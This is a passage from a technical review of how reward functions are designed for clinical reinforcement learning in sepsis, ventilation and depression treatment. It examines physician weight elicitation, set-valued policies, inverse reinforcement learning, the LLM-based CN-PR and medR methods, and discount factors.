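The two survivors differ by 16 reward points, which equals 8 percentage points of survival. A physician who agreed that one day was worth half a percentage point of survival may well disagree that 16 days are worth 8. If so, either the penalty should rise more slowly after the first few days or her original answer was too high.

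The two deaths raise a different problem, because the early death scores 18 points higher. One physician may agree with that order because he or she sees 20 days of unsuccessful treatment as a burden. Another may object that the longer treatment gave the patient a chance to recover. The engineer can explain that the program already counts this chance when it estimates survival, and then ask whether the days themselves were harmful. If the physicians think they were not, the daily penalty should apply only to survivors.

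### How far clinicians agree

Research on clinicians' trade-offs has dealt mainly with treatment decisions, not with the weights in a reward function. One of the larger studies, *Intensive care doctors and nurses personal preferences for Intensive Care* (Anstey, Mitchell and colleagues, 2021), surveyed 233 doctors and 747 nurses from 13 Australian units about when to stop intensive care. Respondents imagined themselves in a series of medical situations and chose between continuing active treatment and stopping it, which meant dying.

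The table shows how much a worse prognosis multiplied the odds of choosing to stop. The first four rows compare an 80% risk with a 20% risk.

| Change in prognosis | Doctors | Nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Going into residential care | 5.33 | 6.41 |
| Needing help with care | 4.29 | 3.94 |
| Problems with memory and concentration | 4.68 | 3.52 |
| Dying despite treatment | 1.65 | 2.02 |
| Seven more weeks of treatment instead of one | 1.41 | 1.74 |

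Doctors and nurses gave broadly similar weights, and both groups gave much less weight to the risk of death than to the risk of losing independence. A reward based only on survival leaves out the outcome they weighted more heavily. But these weights can't be used directly in a reward function, because the alternative to treatment was death. A respondent comparing an 80% risk of death with certain death has less reason to mind the risk than a doctor choosing between two doses.

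The answers also depart from the linear trade-offs that most reward functions assume. Among all staff, raising the risk of death from 20% to 50% multiplied the odds of stopping by 1.19, and raising it from 50% to 80% multiplied them by a further 1.63. A reward of ±100 for survival gives the two increases equal weight. Some answers may be unreliable, since 52% of those who rated the trade-off questions found them difficult or very difficult.

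Anstey and colleagues also asked respondents what the medical consensus in their own unit would be. It matched the respondent's personal preference in 70% of doctors' answers and 69% of nurses', though with only two options, much of that agreement could be due to chance. In 23% of doctors' answers and 27% of nurses', staff expected the unit to continue treatment that they wouldn't want for themselves. A designer who wants to know about values should therefore ask "what would you want here?" rather than "what would you do here?", since answers to the latter tend to reproduce present practice.

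A smaller experiment compared fixed weights with weights that each doctor could adjust. In *Bridging algorithmic prediction and clinical agency* (Kleinerman, Benrimoh and colleagues, 2026), 22 physicians chose antidepressants for three invented patients, using a prototype that displayed the chances of remission and of three side effects for five drugs. One version ranked the drugs using weights that three senior psychiatrists had agreed on, another let the physicians set the weights with sliders, and a third showed only the probabilities.

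The physicians rated the sliders' usefulness at 4.2 out of 5, against 3.4 for the experts' weights and 3.3 for the probabilities alone. They changed their initial choice in 33% of cases with the sliders (about 6 choices), 16% with the experts' weights (about 3) and 26% with the probabilities alone (about 5). With so few changes, the differences could easily be due to chance, and the study doesn't show that the changes were improvements. The physicians' comments show why it may be hard for them to agree on fixed weights. One objected that weighing outcomes is "precisely the clinical work that psychiatrists should be doing". A primary care doctor preferred the experts' weights, which "felt like magic", and questioned the point of AI if physicians had to set the weights themselves.

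### Calculating where the best treatment changes

Physicians need to agree on a weight only if their disagreement affects treatment. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Reward Functions for Randomized Controlled Trial Analysis* (Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy, 2010) presents a method for checking whether it does. The method keeps the outcomes separate and calculates, for each treatment, the range of weights for which that treatment is best.

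Emma, one of Kleinerman and colleagues' invented patients, has moderate depression and worries about sexual dysfunction and weight gain. The predictions for two of the drugs are as follows.

| Drug | Remission | Sexual dysfunction |
|---|---|---|
| Sertraline | 46% | 25% |
| Bupropion | 39% | 5% |

Let δ be the weight on avoiding sexual dysfunction and 1 − δ the weight on remission. The expected scores are

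sertraline: 46(1 − δ) − 25δ = 46 − 71δ

bupropion: 39(1 − δ) − 5δ = 39 − 44δ

Sertraline and bupropion are equal when 27δ = 7, or δ = 0.26. Sertraline is better below that value and bupropion above it. Sertraline produces 7 more remissions and 20 more cases of sexual dysfunction per 100 patients, so it is better for anyone who would accept about three or more such cases for one more remission. If one physician would accept five and another ten, both would choose sertraline, so their disagreement doesn't affect the choice. If one would accept two and the other five, they would choose different drugs and should ask Emma.

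Lizotte and colleagues word the result similarly in the poster *Efficient RL with Multiple Reward Functions for Randomized Clinical Trial Analysis*. In their example, they advise a patient to take one of two treatments if she would trade up to 7 points of symptom reduction for a 1-point improvement in functioning.

When there are several decisions in a row, the method works backwards from the last one. There, each treatment's expected return is a straight line in δ, as for Emma. The best available return follows the highest line at each value of δ, so it bends where the best treatment changes. The method uses this bent line to calculate the returns at the previous decision, and repeats the process back to the first. It assumes that the patient's priorities stay the same throughout.

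*Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions* (Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy, 2012) extended the method to any number of rewards and described the case of three in detail. In a later summary, Lizotte and colleagues applied it to schizophrenia, with symptoms, weight gain and quality of life as the outcomes. The method can also identify treatments that are not best under any weights, so a decision aid can leave them out.

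A program can wrongly discard a treatment because an outcome is missing from its list. Mirtazapine gives Emma a 41% chance of remission and a 3% risk of sexual dysfunction, both better than bupropion's, so a program that considers only these two outcomes would discard bupropion. But mirtazapine has a 50% risk of weight gain, compared with 1.2% for bupropion, and weight gain matters a great deal to Emma. Physicians therefore need to check the list of outcomes before trusting the program's decisions about which treatments to discard.

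If people can rank outcomes but can't assign weights to them, the ranking may be enough. *Optimal treatment strategies for prioritized outcomes* (2024) defines the best treatment rule for outcomes ranked by priority and shows that it maximises average benefit under a large class of weightings. Its example is a trial on preventing HIV and other sexually transmitted infections.

### Returning several near-equal treatments

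Tang and colleagues leave the weights out of the program. They train it on survival and have it return every treatment that is nearly as good as the best, leaving the clinician to choose among them on other grounds. They call this a set-valued policy. Milani Fard and Pineau (2011) introduced this kind of policy in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes* so that doctors could consider side effects, costs and the patient's history.

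For Emma, the program might return every drug whose chance of remission is at least 95% of the best drug's. Sertraline has the best chance, 46%, so the cut-off is 0.95 × 46%, or 43.7%. The only other drug that meets it is venlafaxine, at 44%. Her doctor could then choose venlafaxine because its risk of sexual dysfunction is 10%, compared with 25% for sertraline.

A series of decisions needs more care, because small losses accumulate. If each choice gives up 5% of the best return that is still possible, ten choices can reduce it to 60%. Tang and colleagues therefore require that

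V^π(s) ≥ (1 − ζ) × V*(s)

Here V* is the best return from state s, V^π is the return if the clinician always picks the worst treatment in the set, and ζ is the permitted loss. The program first estimates V* by ordinary Q-learning. It then learns a second set of Q-values, calculated as if the clinician will make the worst permitted choice at every later step, and includes a treatment only if its Q-value from this second set reaches the limit.

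Tang and colleagues tested the method on 20,940 patients with sepsis, with a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death in hospital. At ζ = 0.05, half of the states had more than one acceptable treatment. Always following the single best recommendation had an estimated value of 91.6 by one method of off-policy evaluation and 92.2 by another. Choosing among the acceptable treatments lowered these estimates to 84.3 and 89.7. The theoretical guarantee doesn't cover this model, because it requires non-negative rewards and patients who never return to an earlier state.

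The loss of survival that a percentage margin permits depends on the rewards assigned to survival and death. Suppose the best treatment gives an 80% chance of survival. With rewards of +100 and −100, its value is 60, and a 5% margin allows treatments with values down to 57, or 78.5% survival. With rewards of 100 and 0, its value is 80, and the same margin allows treatments down to 76% survival. The best treatment is the same in both cases, but the permitted loss grows from 1.5 to 4 percentage points. Physicians should therefore set the margin in percentage points of survival.

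Tang and colleagues found more interchangeable treatments for healthier patients and suggest that the choice matters less when a patient is stable. The percentage margin must explain part of this, since 5% of a high value is a wider margin than 5% of a low one. They also found that the program often rated very high doses of both fluid and vasopressor as equivalent to no treatment. They attribute this to some patients being so ill that either approach leads to a similar result. But a treatment needed to appear only five times in a state's training records to be considered, so the estimate for no treatment may rest on very few patients, and a physician should reject a set that includes both options rather than choose from it.

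The method also can't help a patient who would knowingly accept a worse chance on the main outcome. Bupropion is outside Emma's set, even though she might give up 7 percentage points of remission to avoid the side effects. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* (Templin, Song and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to set-valued policies in general.

### When patients and physicians want different things

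Physicians are often asked to guess what patients would want, and they are not very good at it. In *Mind the gap*, the rank correlation between patients' weights and urologists' estimates of them averaged 0.33. Ignoring ties, this means that urologists on average put about two-thirds of the pairs of features in the same order as the patient, compared with half for random guessing.

Staff and the public also differed in the Australian survey. A high risk of residential care multiplied the odds of choosing to stop treatment by 6.1 among intensive care staff and by 2.1 among 984 members of the public who answered an almost identical survey. When the prognosis was good, the public was more likely than staff to stop. Replacing patients' answers with those of staff would therefore shift some decisions toward stopping treatment and others toward continuing it.

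Asking patients doesn't produce one correct set of weights either. In *Patient preferences as human factors for health data recommender systems*, 23 orthopaedic patients divided 100 points among five goals, including mobility, pain relief and cost. One patient gave 70 points to a single goal, and each of four goals got zero points from at least one patient. Few patients' weights were close to the average, so a policy trained on average weights would suit few of them.

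Templin and colleagues propose learning how much weight to give to patients and to physicians. They tested the idea on 10,000 simulated cases in which a program had to predict an outcome such as whether a patient would take her medication. A language model supplied a community version and a physician version of each case. The program made a prediction from each and combined them:

combined score = α × community score + (1 − α) × physician score

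It adjusted α according to how well the result agreed with simulated feedback from the community and physicians. The community feedback covered every case but contained random errors, while the physician feedback covered only some cases and was biased towards predicting that the patient would take the drug.

The weight α usually shifted away from the less reliable side, as intended, but often too far. When only one side's feedback was poor, α moved close to 0 or 1, although predictions were most accurate when it was between about 0.4 and 0.6. When neither side's feedback contained errors, α still drifted towards 1, which ignores the physicians. The program was learning to satisfy the people giving feedback rather than to predict the outcome accurately.

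No real patients or physicians took part, and the simulation had a correct answer to check α against, which a conflict over values does not have. If a patient would trade two months of life for fewer side effects and her doctor would not, neither has made a prediction error, so more feedback can't reveal the right α. For a decision about the patient's own life, her informed preference should normally prevail within the limits of safe treatment. A program can help by showing her and her doctor the weights at which the best treatment changes.

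### Agreement on a bad target

Agreement among physicians doesn't make a surrogate safe. Before the CAST trial, a panel of cardiologists might well have agreed to reward fewer extra heartbeats. In the exchange-rate procedure, physicians should therefore name the trial that supports each surrogate, or say that none exists. A surrogate with no supporting trial can still be used as a potential for reward shaping, which speeds up learning without changing the best policy.

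Current practice can bias physicians' answers in a similar way, because an unfamiliar course of treatment may look wrong even when the patient does well. Hiding the treatments during the paired comparisons helps, since physicians then judge what happened to the patient. They can review the recommended doses separately, as they do when they inspect simulated patient courses using Ji and colleagues' method.

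Some designers deliberately stay close to current practice. In *Defining admissible rewards for high-confidence policy evaluation in batch reinforcement learning*, Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez accept only reward functions whose policies don't perform too differently from past treatment and can be evaluated with confidence on the records. This is a sensible safeguard against extreme recommendations, but if current practice is mistaken, it may exclude the reward that would correct it.

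### Reward design as the bottleneck

Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup argue in their 2025 position paper, *Reward the Reward Designer*, that reward engineering is the bottleneck in applying reinforcement learning to clinical data collected over time. Medicine, unlike a game, has no natural score, so researchers have to construct one, validate it and interpret it. Basu and colleagues draw practical guidelines for this from case studies. They also want the field to benchmark reward designs, publish them and reward them as research contributions in their own right.

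Reward design deserves more attention. Xu and colleagues, who cite the position paper, note that small changes in the reward's weights can profoundly alter a policy. But reward design is not the only bottleneck. A better reward would not have stopped Gottesman and colleagues' recommendations from changing with the random starting point, nor would it have supplied the missing records of untreated patients with severe sepsis.

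Zhao recommends that researchers document who chose the objective, whose outcomes count and which safety rules the policy may never break, and that they make sensitivity to the reward a main analysis. If small changes in the weights produce very different policies, Zhao writes, the study "has discovered a specification problem, not selected a winner". The range of exchange rates that physicians give is a natural set of weights to test. If the recommended treatment changes within that range, the choice should stay with the patient and her doctor.

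## Learning the reward from records, comparisons and notes

Asking physicians for reward weights takes time, and their answers differ. Researchers have therefore tried to derive the reward from existing material. Doctors' recorded decisions suggest what they were aiming for, discharge summaries describe how each patient fared, and a language model trained on medical texts can propose a formula. In each case, a program supplies numbers that a designer would otherwise choose.

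### Inferring the reward from doctors' decisions

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with recorded decisions and looks for a reward under which they would be best, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the best policy under a given reward. It is a minority approach in medicine. The review *State of the Art of Machine Learning–Enabled Clinical Decision Support* covers six papers on intensive care treatment, two of which used it.

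The simplest version describes each state by a list of features φ(s), such as whether the breathing rate is in range, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum w·φ(s). The expected return of a policy π is then w·μ(π), where μ(π) is the average discounted total of each feature under that policy. The program looks for weights that satisfy

w·μ(doctors) ≥ w·μ(π) for every other policy π

A method called apprenticeship learning searches for them in a loop.

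1. Guess the weights.
2. Train the best policy for those weights.
3. Estimate the feature totals that this policy would produce.
4. Choose new weights under which the doctors outscore every policy found so far by the widest possible margin.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the newest policy's feature totals come close to the doctors'.

Steps 2 and 3 require knowing what would happen to patients under a policy that nobody has followed. *Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (2020) points out that classic methods get this from interaction with the environment or from full knowledge of its dynamics. Neither is available from hospital records, so the program has to estimate the dynamics from the records, and errors in that estimate carry over into the weights.

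### Ventilation and sedation

*Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* (Yu, Liu and Zhao, 2019) applied the idea to deciding when to take a patient off a ventilator. The work started from a reward that Prasad and colleagues had set by hand, following a weaning protocol at the University of Pennsylvania's hospital, as Liu, See and colleagues (2020) describe in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*. Yu and colleagues kept the terms of that reward and used inverse reinforcement learning to find the seven weights.

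| Weight | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| C1 | Breathing rate, heart rate and blood pH within range |
| C2 | A change of more than 20% in one of these between steps (penalty) |
| C3 | Taking the patient off the ventilator |
| C4 | Staying off it |
| C5 | Being off it with oxygen readings or settings outside the limits for removal (penalty) |
| C6 | Each further step on the ventilator |
| C7 | Going back on it (penalty) |

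The team extracted 8,860 admissions from MIMIC-III, then excluded patients who were ventilated for less than 24 hours or were not successfully discharged. At each ten-minute step, the model chooses whether to ventilate the patient and which of four levels of the sedative propofol to give.

Apprenticeship learning did not converge. Yu and colleagues attributed this to features whose totals grow with the length of stay and the number of times a patient goes on and off the ventilator. Those totals also depend on factors such as bed shortages, so they did not distinguish expert decisions from poor ones.

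The team switched to a Bayesian method, which assumes that doctors usually choose well but sometimes don't. If a candidate reward R gives action a in state s the Q-value Q(s, a), the chance that a doctor chooses a is

Pr(a | s, R) = exp(αQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(αQ(s, b))

The sum runs over all available actions b, and a larger α means that doctors pick the best action more often. Multiplying the probabilities of all recorded decisions gives the probability of the records under R. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of R given the records.

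Suppose that keeping the ventilator has a Q-value of 5 and removing it has a Q-value of 4 under one set of weights, and that these values are swapped under another set. With α = 1, doctors would keep the ventilator 73% of the time under the first set and 27% under the second. If they kept it in 7 of 10 cases, their decisions are 55 times as likely under the first set as under the second. If the two sets were considered equally likely beforehand, the first now has a probability of 98%.

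Yu and colleagues report that clinicians pay more attention to physiological stability, such as steady heart and breathing rates, than to the oxygenation criteria that earlier reinforcement learning work had supported. This is plausible, but the weights are hard to compare because the stability term counts at every step, while the oxygenation penalty counts only when the patient is off the ventilator.

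The weight on stability also covers three measurements of very different size. For each, the formula gives

σ(v − lower limit) − σ(v − upper limit) + ½

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. A breathing rate in the middle of its range scores about 1.5 and one far outside it about 0.5. Blood pH varies by tenths of a unit, so if it enters the formula in its usual units, with limits of 7.3 and 7.45, it scores 0.537 at a healthy 7.38 and 0.536 at a life-threatening 7.0. The learned weight would then contain almost no information about how much doctors care about pH.

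### When doctors are wrong, or want something else

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the recorded care was close to the best possible, as Riachi and colleagues note. Leaving out patients who died does not ensure this, because patients can survive badly timed decisions. Excluding them also removes any information about how much risk of death doctors would accept to shorten time on the ventilator.

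Even skilled doctors act on mistaken beliefs and under constraints. If patients stay on ventilators over a weekend because few staff are available to take them off, the program may infer that doctors value longer ventilation. Records from cardiology wards before the CAST trial would lead it to infer that doctors valued reducing extra heartbeats. Those doctors wanted their patients to live and mistakenly believed the drugs would help, but the inferred reward would treat fewer extra heartbeats as the goal.

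The second weakness is that many rewards can explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere makes all policies equally good, including the doctors'. Doubling every weight, or adding a potential-based shaping term, does not change the best policy. These ambiguities do little harm, but others matter when the program looks for better treatments. Doctors who wait for a patient's breathing to slow before removing the ventilator may value slow breathing in itself, or they may take it as a sign that she can breathe unaided. The records fit both explanations, but propofol slows breathing, so a program trained on the first could increase its reward by sedating her more heavily.

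Some later studies, including *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, train policies on inferred rewards. A more modest use, checking inferred rewards against clinicians' stated goals, seems safer. *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features* (2019) infers the rewards behind vasopressor choices in sepsis partly for this purpose. If physicians say that a day off the ventilator is worth half a percentage point of survival but their decisions imply two points, a designer can ask them why. The reason may be a bed shortage or something the interviews missed.

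### Learning from comparisons

Preference learning doesn't require good care in the records. It needs judgements that one patient's course went better than another's, and a judge can make these even if both patients were treated badly. Most systems use the Bradley-Terry formula, which converts the total rewards of two courses, R_A and R_B, into the chance that a judge prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

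If the current reward function gives A a total of 3 and B a total of 1, the predicted chance that the judge prefers A is 88%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the judge's choice. It is 0.13 if the judge preferred A and 2.13 if the judge preferred B. The program adjusts the reward function to lower the loss over all pairs. Adding the same amount to both totals does not change the loss, so comparisons show which course went better but not whether either went well.

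A comparison also doesn't show which step made one course preferable. The program has to find measurements and doses that are common in preferred courses and rare in the others, which takes thousands of pairs. Collecting that many judgements from physicians is expensive.

### CN-PR and the discharge summary

In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) obtained the judgements from discharge summaries, which doctors already write for almost every patient. Their method, Clinical Narrative-informed Preference Rewards (CN-PR), uses 25,370 intensive care stays of patients with sepsis in MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III. Of these patients, 3,877 died.

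The language model GPT-OSS-120B scored each course from 1 to 5, using the summary and the patient's initial SOFA score, length of stay and dialysis status.

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Died suddenly or early, in a way that different care might have changed |
| 2 | Died after a long or expected decline |
| 3 | Survived with severe lasting damage, or moved to comfort care |
| 4 | Survived and is recovering, with significant remaining problems |
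| 5 | Survived with a good recovery |

This scale already contains value judgements. It ranks a drawn-out death above a sudden one, and it normally gives no more than a 3 to a patient who chooses comfort care and leaves for a hospice.

The model also rated from 0 to 1 how much each summary revealed about the treatment of sepsis. The program then paired courses with different scores and trained a neural network to give each four-hour step a reward, based on the patient's measurements and doses. For a better course A and a worse course B, the loss is

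(score gap) × (relevance of A) × (relevance of B) × ln(1 + exp(m − (R_A − R_B)))

The required margin m grows with the score gap. A pair scored 5 and 1 with relevance ratings of 0.9 and 0.8 has a weight of 2.88, while a pair scored 5 and 4 with ratings of 0.5 each has a weight of 0.25. After training, the network needs only measurements and doses, so the system would not have to read notes at the bedside.

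This formula implicitly sets how much each difference in outcome counts. The margin depends only on the score gap, so the training target is the same extra separation between scores 1 and 2, which are two kinds of death, as between score 2 and score 3, at which the patient survives. Few physicians would consider those two differences equal.

Tan and colleagues later clip the step rewards and squeeze them into the range from −1 to 1. This preserves the ranking of individual steps but can reverse the ranking of whole courses of treatment. For example, a course with step rewards of 3 and 0 totals 3, while a course with two rewards of 1.2 totals 2.4. After squeezing with tanh, the totals are about 1.0 and 1.7, so the second course ranks higher.

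### How well the scores and the reward held up

Three clinicians, all co-authors, scored 150 summaries on the same scale. The table shows averages over pairs of raters. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and a value of 1 means perfect agreement. The version used here gives large disagreements more weight than small ones.

| | Two clinicians | Language model and clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Course score, kappa | 0.917 | 0.910 |
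| Course score, rank correlation | 0.931 | 0.923 |
| Same course score | 73.6% | 72.2% |
| Course scores within one point | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| Relevance rating, kappa | 0.684 | 0.661 |

The language model scored the summaries about as consistently as the clinicians did. Some of this agreement was easy to reach, because each summary states whether the patient died, which is enough to separate scores 1 and 2 from the rest. Measuring agreement only on the summaries of survivors would be a harder test.

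Tan and colleagues then compared their reward with three standard ones. The first uses only survival, the second combines survival with SOFA and lactate, and the third combines survival with NEWS2, a score of abnormal vital signs. The table gives rank correlations between each patient's total reward and three results.

| Reward | Hospital death | Days free of organ support, first week | Discharge destination |
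|---|---|---|---|
| CN-PR | −0.57 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Survival only | −0.64 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| SOFA and lactate | −0.63 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| NEWS2 | −0.48 | 0.22 | 0.41 |

When the team shuffled the scores among patients and retrained, the correlations almost disappeared, so the learned reward depends on the content of the summaries. Its advantage on discharge destination arises partly because the language model had that information when it scored the courses.

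The correlation with death is puzzlingly strong. If 15% of patients die, even a continuous score that ranked every survivor above every patient who died would have a rank correlation of only about −0.62. A correlation of −0.57 implies that the survivor has the higher total in 96% of pairs of one survivor and one patient who died. The other three rewards include the outcome directly, but CN-PR's network receives only measurements and doses from a window of at most 72 hours. That accuracy would be remarkable even for a model built to predict death, and somebody should reproduce it independently.

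Tan and colleagues used the same algorithm to train one policy on each reward, then compared the policies. For each policy, they measured how far patients' actual doses were from the recommended doses and related that distance to the patients' outcomes, adjusting for age, initial severity and other illnesses. The table shows the change in outcome associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in distance.

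| | CN-PR | Survival only | SOFA and lactate | NEWS2 | Random doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of hospital death | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.31 | −0.01 |
| Support-free days, first week | −0.84 | −0.62 | −0.64 | −0.49 | 0.21 |
| Hours until shock ends | 7.8 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 6.5 | −4.2 |
| Fluid per step (ml) | 61 | 18 | 17 | 32 | 15 |

CN-PR does about as well as the survival reward on mortality. Patients whose treatment differed more from the CN-PR policy had 1.6 times the odds of dying. CN-PR has the strongest associations on the other measures, and Tan and colleagues conclude that its policy is associated with better recovery and less treatment. They also state that these associations don't establish cause.

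Part of the advantage comes from how they measured it. CN-PR favours low doses, so a patient who received high doses is automatically further from its policy, and the definitions of support-free days and shock both count vasopressor use. The last column, for random recommendations, gives a sense of the size of this problem. These recommendations ignore the patient, so the distance from them depends only on the doctors' doses and chance. One standard deviation of that distance is associated with a 4.2-hour difference in the duration of shock, more than half the figure for CN-PR.

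In 4,404 patients from Amsterdam, CN-PR again had the strongest associations with support-free days and the end of shock. But the random policy again had a clear association with shock (−3.3 hours), so this result has the same weakness as the earlier one.

### Judging decisions by how they ended

Suppose two patients in the same condition receive the same dose, and each has an 80% chance of survival. One recovers and her course is scored 5, while the other dies and the course is scored 1. The decision was equally good in both cases, so the difference in scores is due to luck. Luck affects a reward for survival in the same way, but it evens out over thousands of patients.

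Differences in severity between patients do not average out, so they can confound the learned reward. The CN-PR reward falls as doses rise in patients with a SOFA score below 5, which could reflect either this confounding or real harm from the drugs. The program cannot determine which explanation is right from a summary that describes a difficult course. The summary also covers the whole hospital stay, so an infection in the third week can lower the score of decisions made in the first three days.

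Xu and colleagues, whose senior author also worked on CN-PR, tried a more direct version by giving a language model each patient's full course and outcome and asking it to spread +15 or −15 over the steps that mattered most. They report that knowing the outcome led the model to invent good or bad marks along the whole course. They argue that a training signal should use only information available at the time of the decision.

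That rule is too strict because it would also rule out a reward for survival. A discharge summary is good evidence of how a patient fared, which a reward has to measure, but poor evidence of whether the treatment was right. Researchers could test how much hindsight matters by having clinicians score the same hospital courses from notes written during the stay, without knowing the outcome. Tan and colleagues suggest that future work use such notes for a different purpose, to learn rewards that change over time.

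### medR and rewards written by a language model

Xu and colleagues' own system, medR, uses a language model to write the reward function as computer code. The model first receives statistics on each measurement, such as how often it is missing and how it correlates with death and with doses, and selects the most useful ones by repeated voting. Clinicians check the selection. For sepsis it consisted of SOFA, base excess (a measure of acid in the blood), lactate, urine output, blood pressure and heart rate. The model then writes 20 candidate functions of the form

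R = γΦ(s′, t + 1) − Φ(s, t) − λC(a)

Φ(s, t) = δ(t) × Σ (weight × survival score × confidence)

The *survival* score is high when a measurement is near its healthy value. *Confidence* falls as a reading gets older, and δ(t) shrinks the whole potential over time to discourage long stays. The *competence* term, C(a), penalizes each dose. In the sample sepsis function, blood pressure scores best at 75 mmHg, a six-hour-old reading keeps 37% of its weight, and δ halves every 48 hours.

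The formula has the same form as potential-based shaping, but there is no underlying survival reward. The guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged requires the potential to be zero at the end of the course. If it were zero here, only the penalty for treatment would remain, and the best policy would give no drugs.

The size of that penalty therefore matters a great deal. In the sample function, the potential lies between 0 and 1, and the lowest vasopressor dose subtracts 0.0625 from the reward each hour. After 16 hours the total penalty equals the largest possible improvement in the potential, so longer treatment always loses more reward than it can gain, even for a patient who would die without the drug. Xu and colleagues trained their policies with an algorithm that stays close to doctors' choices, which would hide such a fault. The printed code also never defines a variable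 it uses for the competence component, and the dialysis function has a similar gap, so neither would run as printed.

### Whether medR's scores are independent

To choose among the 20 candidates, Xu and colleagues calculate three scores from the records.

- Survival fitness is the correlation between a patient's total reward and a reference score, which adds 1 for survival to the share of steps with SOFA close to its starting value.
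- Confidence fitness is higher when patients with older readings earn less reward.
- Competence fitness is the correlation with improvement in the measurements minus a charge for dose.

The program picks the candidate reward that best balances these scores. The chosen rewards scored 0.68, 0.57 and 0.69 for sepsis; 0.69, 0.82 and 0.61 for ventilation; and 0.60, 0.66 and 0.60 for dialysis.

Two of the scores measure properties the language model was told to build into the reward. A reward that discounts old readings and penalizes doses will do well on these scores, whereas the older rewards in the comparison were designed to do neither. Xu and colleagues acknowledge using the scores both to select rewards and to evaluate them. They defend this by noting that the scores aren't used to train the policy, and they test the reward on separate patients. This protects against choosing a reward that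 fits the selection patients by chance, but selection and evaluation still use the same definition of a good reward.

Survival fitness is a more independent measure, because the medR reward doesn't include mortality. A simpler method, in which GPT-5 wrote a sepsis reward from a short description, scored 0.73 on survival fitness, while medR scored 0.68. The reference score is also flawed. Xu and colleagues describe it as penalising a rise in SOFA, but the printed formula uses the absolute difference, so it penalises a fall from 10 to 4 as much as a rise from 10 to 16.

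The team also estimated returns by importance sampling, scoring every policy with one reward that another language model, DeepSeek-R1, had written.

| Task | Patients | Doctors | Best competing reward | Best medR version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 7,501 | −54.50 | −13.12 | −12.37 |
| Ventilation | 2,168 | −56.94 | −20.72 | −18.42 |
| Dialysis | 857 | −87.61 | −34.95 | −34.73 |

On this common measure, medR ranks first in each task, but its 95% confidence interval always overlaps with that of the best competitor. For dialysis, medR's interval runs from −52.70 to −16.53. Xu and colleagues describe the results as 77.3%, 66.7% and 60.3% better than the doctors'. These percentages depend on where zero falls on the scale, so adding 100 points to every return would raise the sepsis figure from 77.3% to 93%.

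The common measure is itself a reward from a language model, so it may, like medR, give higher scores to low doses and normal readings. Deaths would be a better measure, despite the known limits of estimating them from records.

### What physicians still have to supply

| Method | What it learns from | What physicians still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Recorded decisions | The list of terms, and which decisions were mistaken or forced by circumstances |
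| CN-PR | Scored discharge summaries | The meaning of each score, the distance between scores, and a check on a sample |
| medR | A language model's medical knowledge and summary statistics | A check on the chosen measurements, the price of a dose, and the outcome for comparing candidates |

Learning the reward from records, comparisons or notes saves work on the details, but somebody still has to decide how much survival a better recovery or a lower dose is worth. With hand-set weights, a designer can calculate this trade-off by dividing one weight by another. A neural network such as CN-PR's has no single weight to divide, so the designer has to calculate total rewards for complete treatment courses, such as those of a patient who recovers slowly and one who dies early. Physicians can check those totals against their own ranking of the courses, as they would with hand-set weights.

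## Setting the discount factor

The designer must choose how heavily to discount later rewards, whether physicians wrote the reward function or a program learned it. Komorowski et al., Fox et al., Yousuf et al. and Tan et al. all trained policies with a discount factor of 0.99. Their time steps range from five minutes to four hours, so the same factor gives very different weights to a result three days away.

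### Three jobs for one number

The discount factor γ sets how much a patient's later health counts compared with her health now, which is a value judgement. It also determines how far ahead rewards influence the policy. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), which gives a rough planning horizon of 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and 20 steps at γ = 0.95. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, and at γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps ahead has 37% of the weight of an immediate one. A lower γ also limits how far errors in estimated Q-values spread from one step to the next, which matters when data are scarce.

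These jobs can call for different values. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) therefore separates the evaluation discount factor, which is part of the definition of good performance, from the guidance discount factor, which the program uses while learning. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *AdaGamma* that if the real aim is an undiscounted total, a γ below 1 is a choice about estimation, not a property of the task. In a clinical system, physicians can help set the evaluation value, while the guidance value depends on the data.

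### Discounting as a guard against error

Q-learning builds each Q-value from the estimate for the next step, multiplied by γ. If every step adds an error of size e, the total error can reach e/(1 − γ), which is 100e at γ = 0.99 and 20e at γ = 0.95.

Jiang and colleagues explain the benefit of a lower γ by fixing the reward function and counting the policies that could be best under some set of transition probabilities. At γ = 0 there is only one, provided each state has a single action with the highest immediate reward. The number never falls as γ rises, and when γ is close to 1, almost every policy could be best. A model with 10 states and 2 actions has 1,024 policies, and typically at least 256 of them can be best when γ is high enough. With more candidates and the same data, the program is more likely to pick a policy that fits chance patterns.

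They also prove an upper limit on how much return the learned policy loses compared with the best one. With probability 1 − δ, the loss is at most

(γₑ − γ) / ((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) × R + 2R / (1 − γ)² × √(ln(2SAΠ/δ) / 2n)

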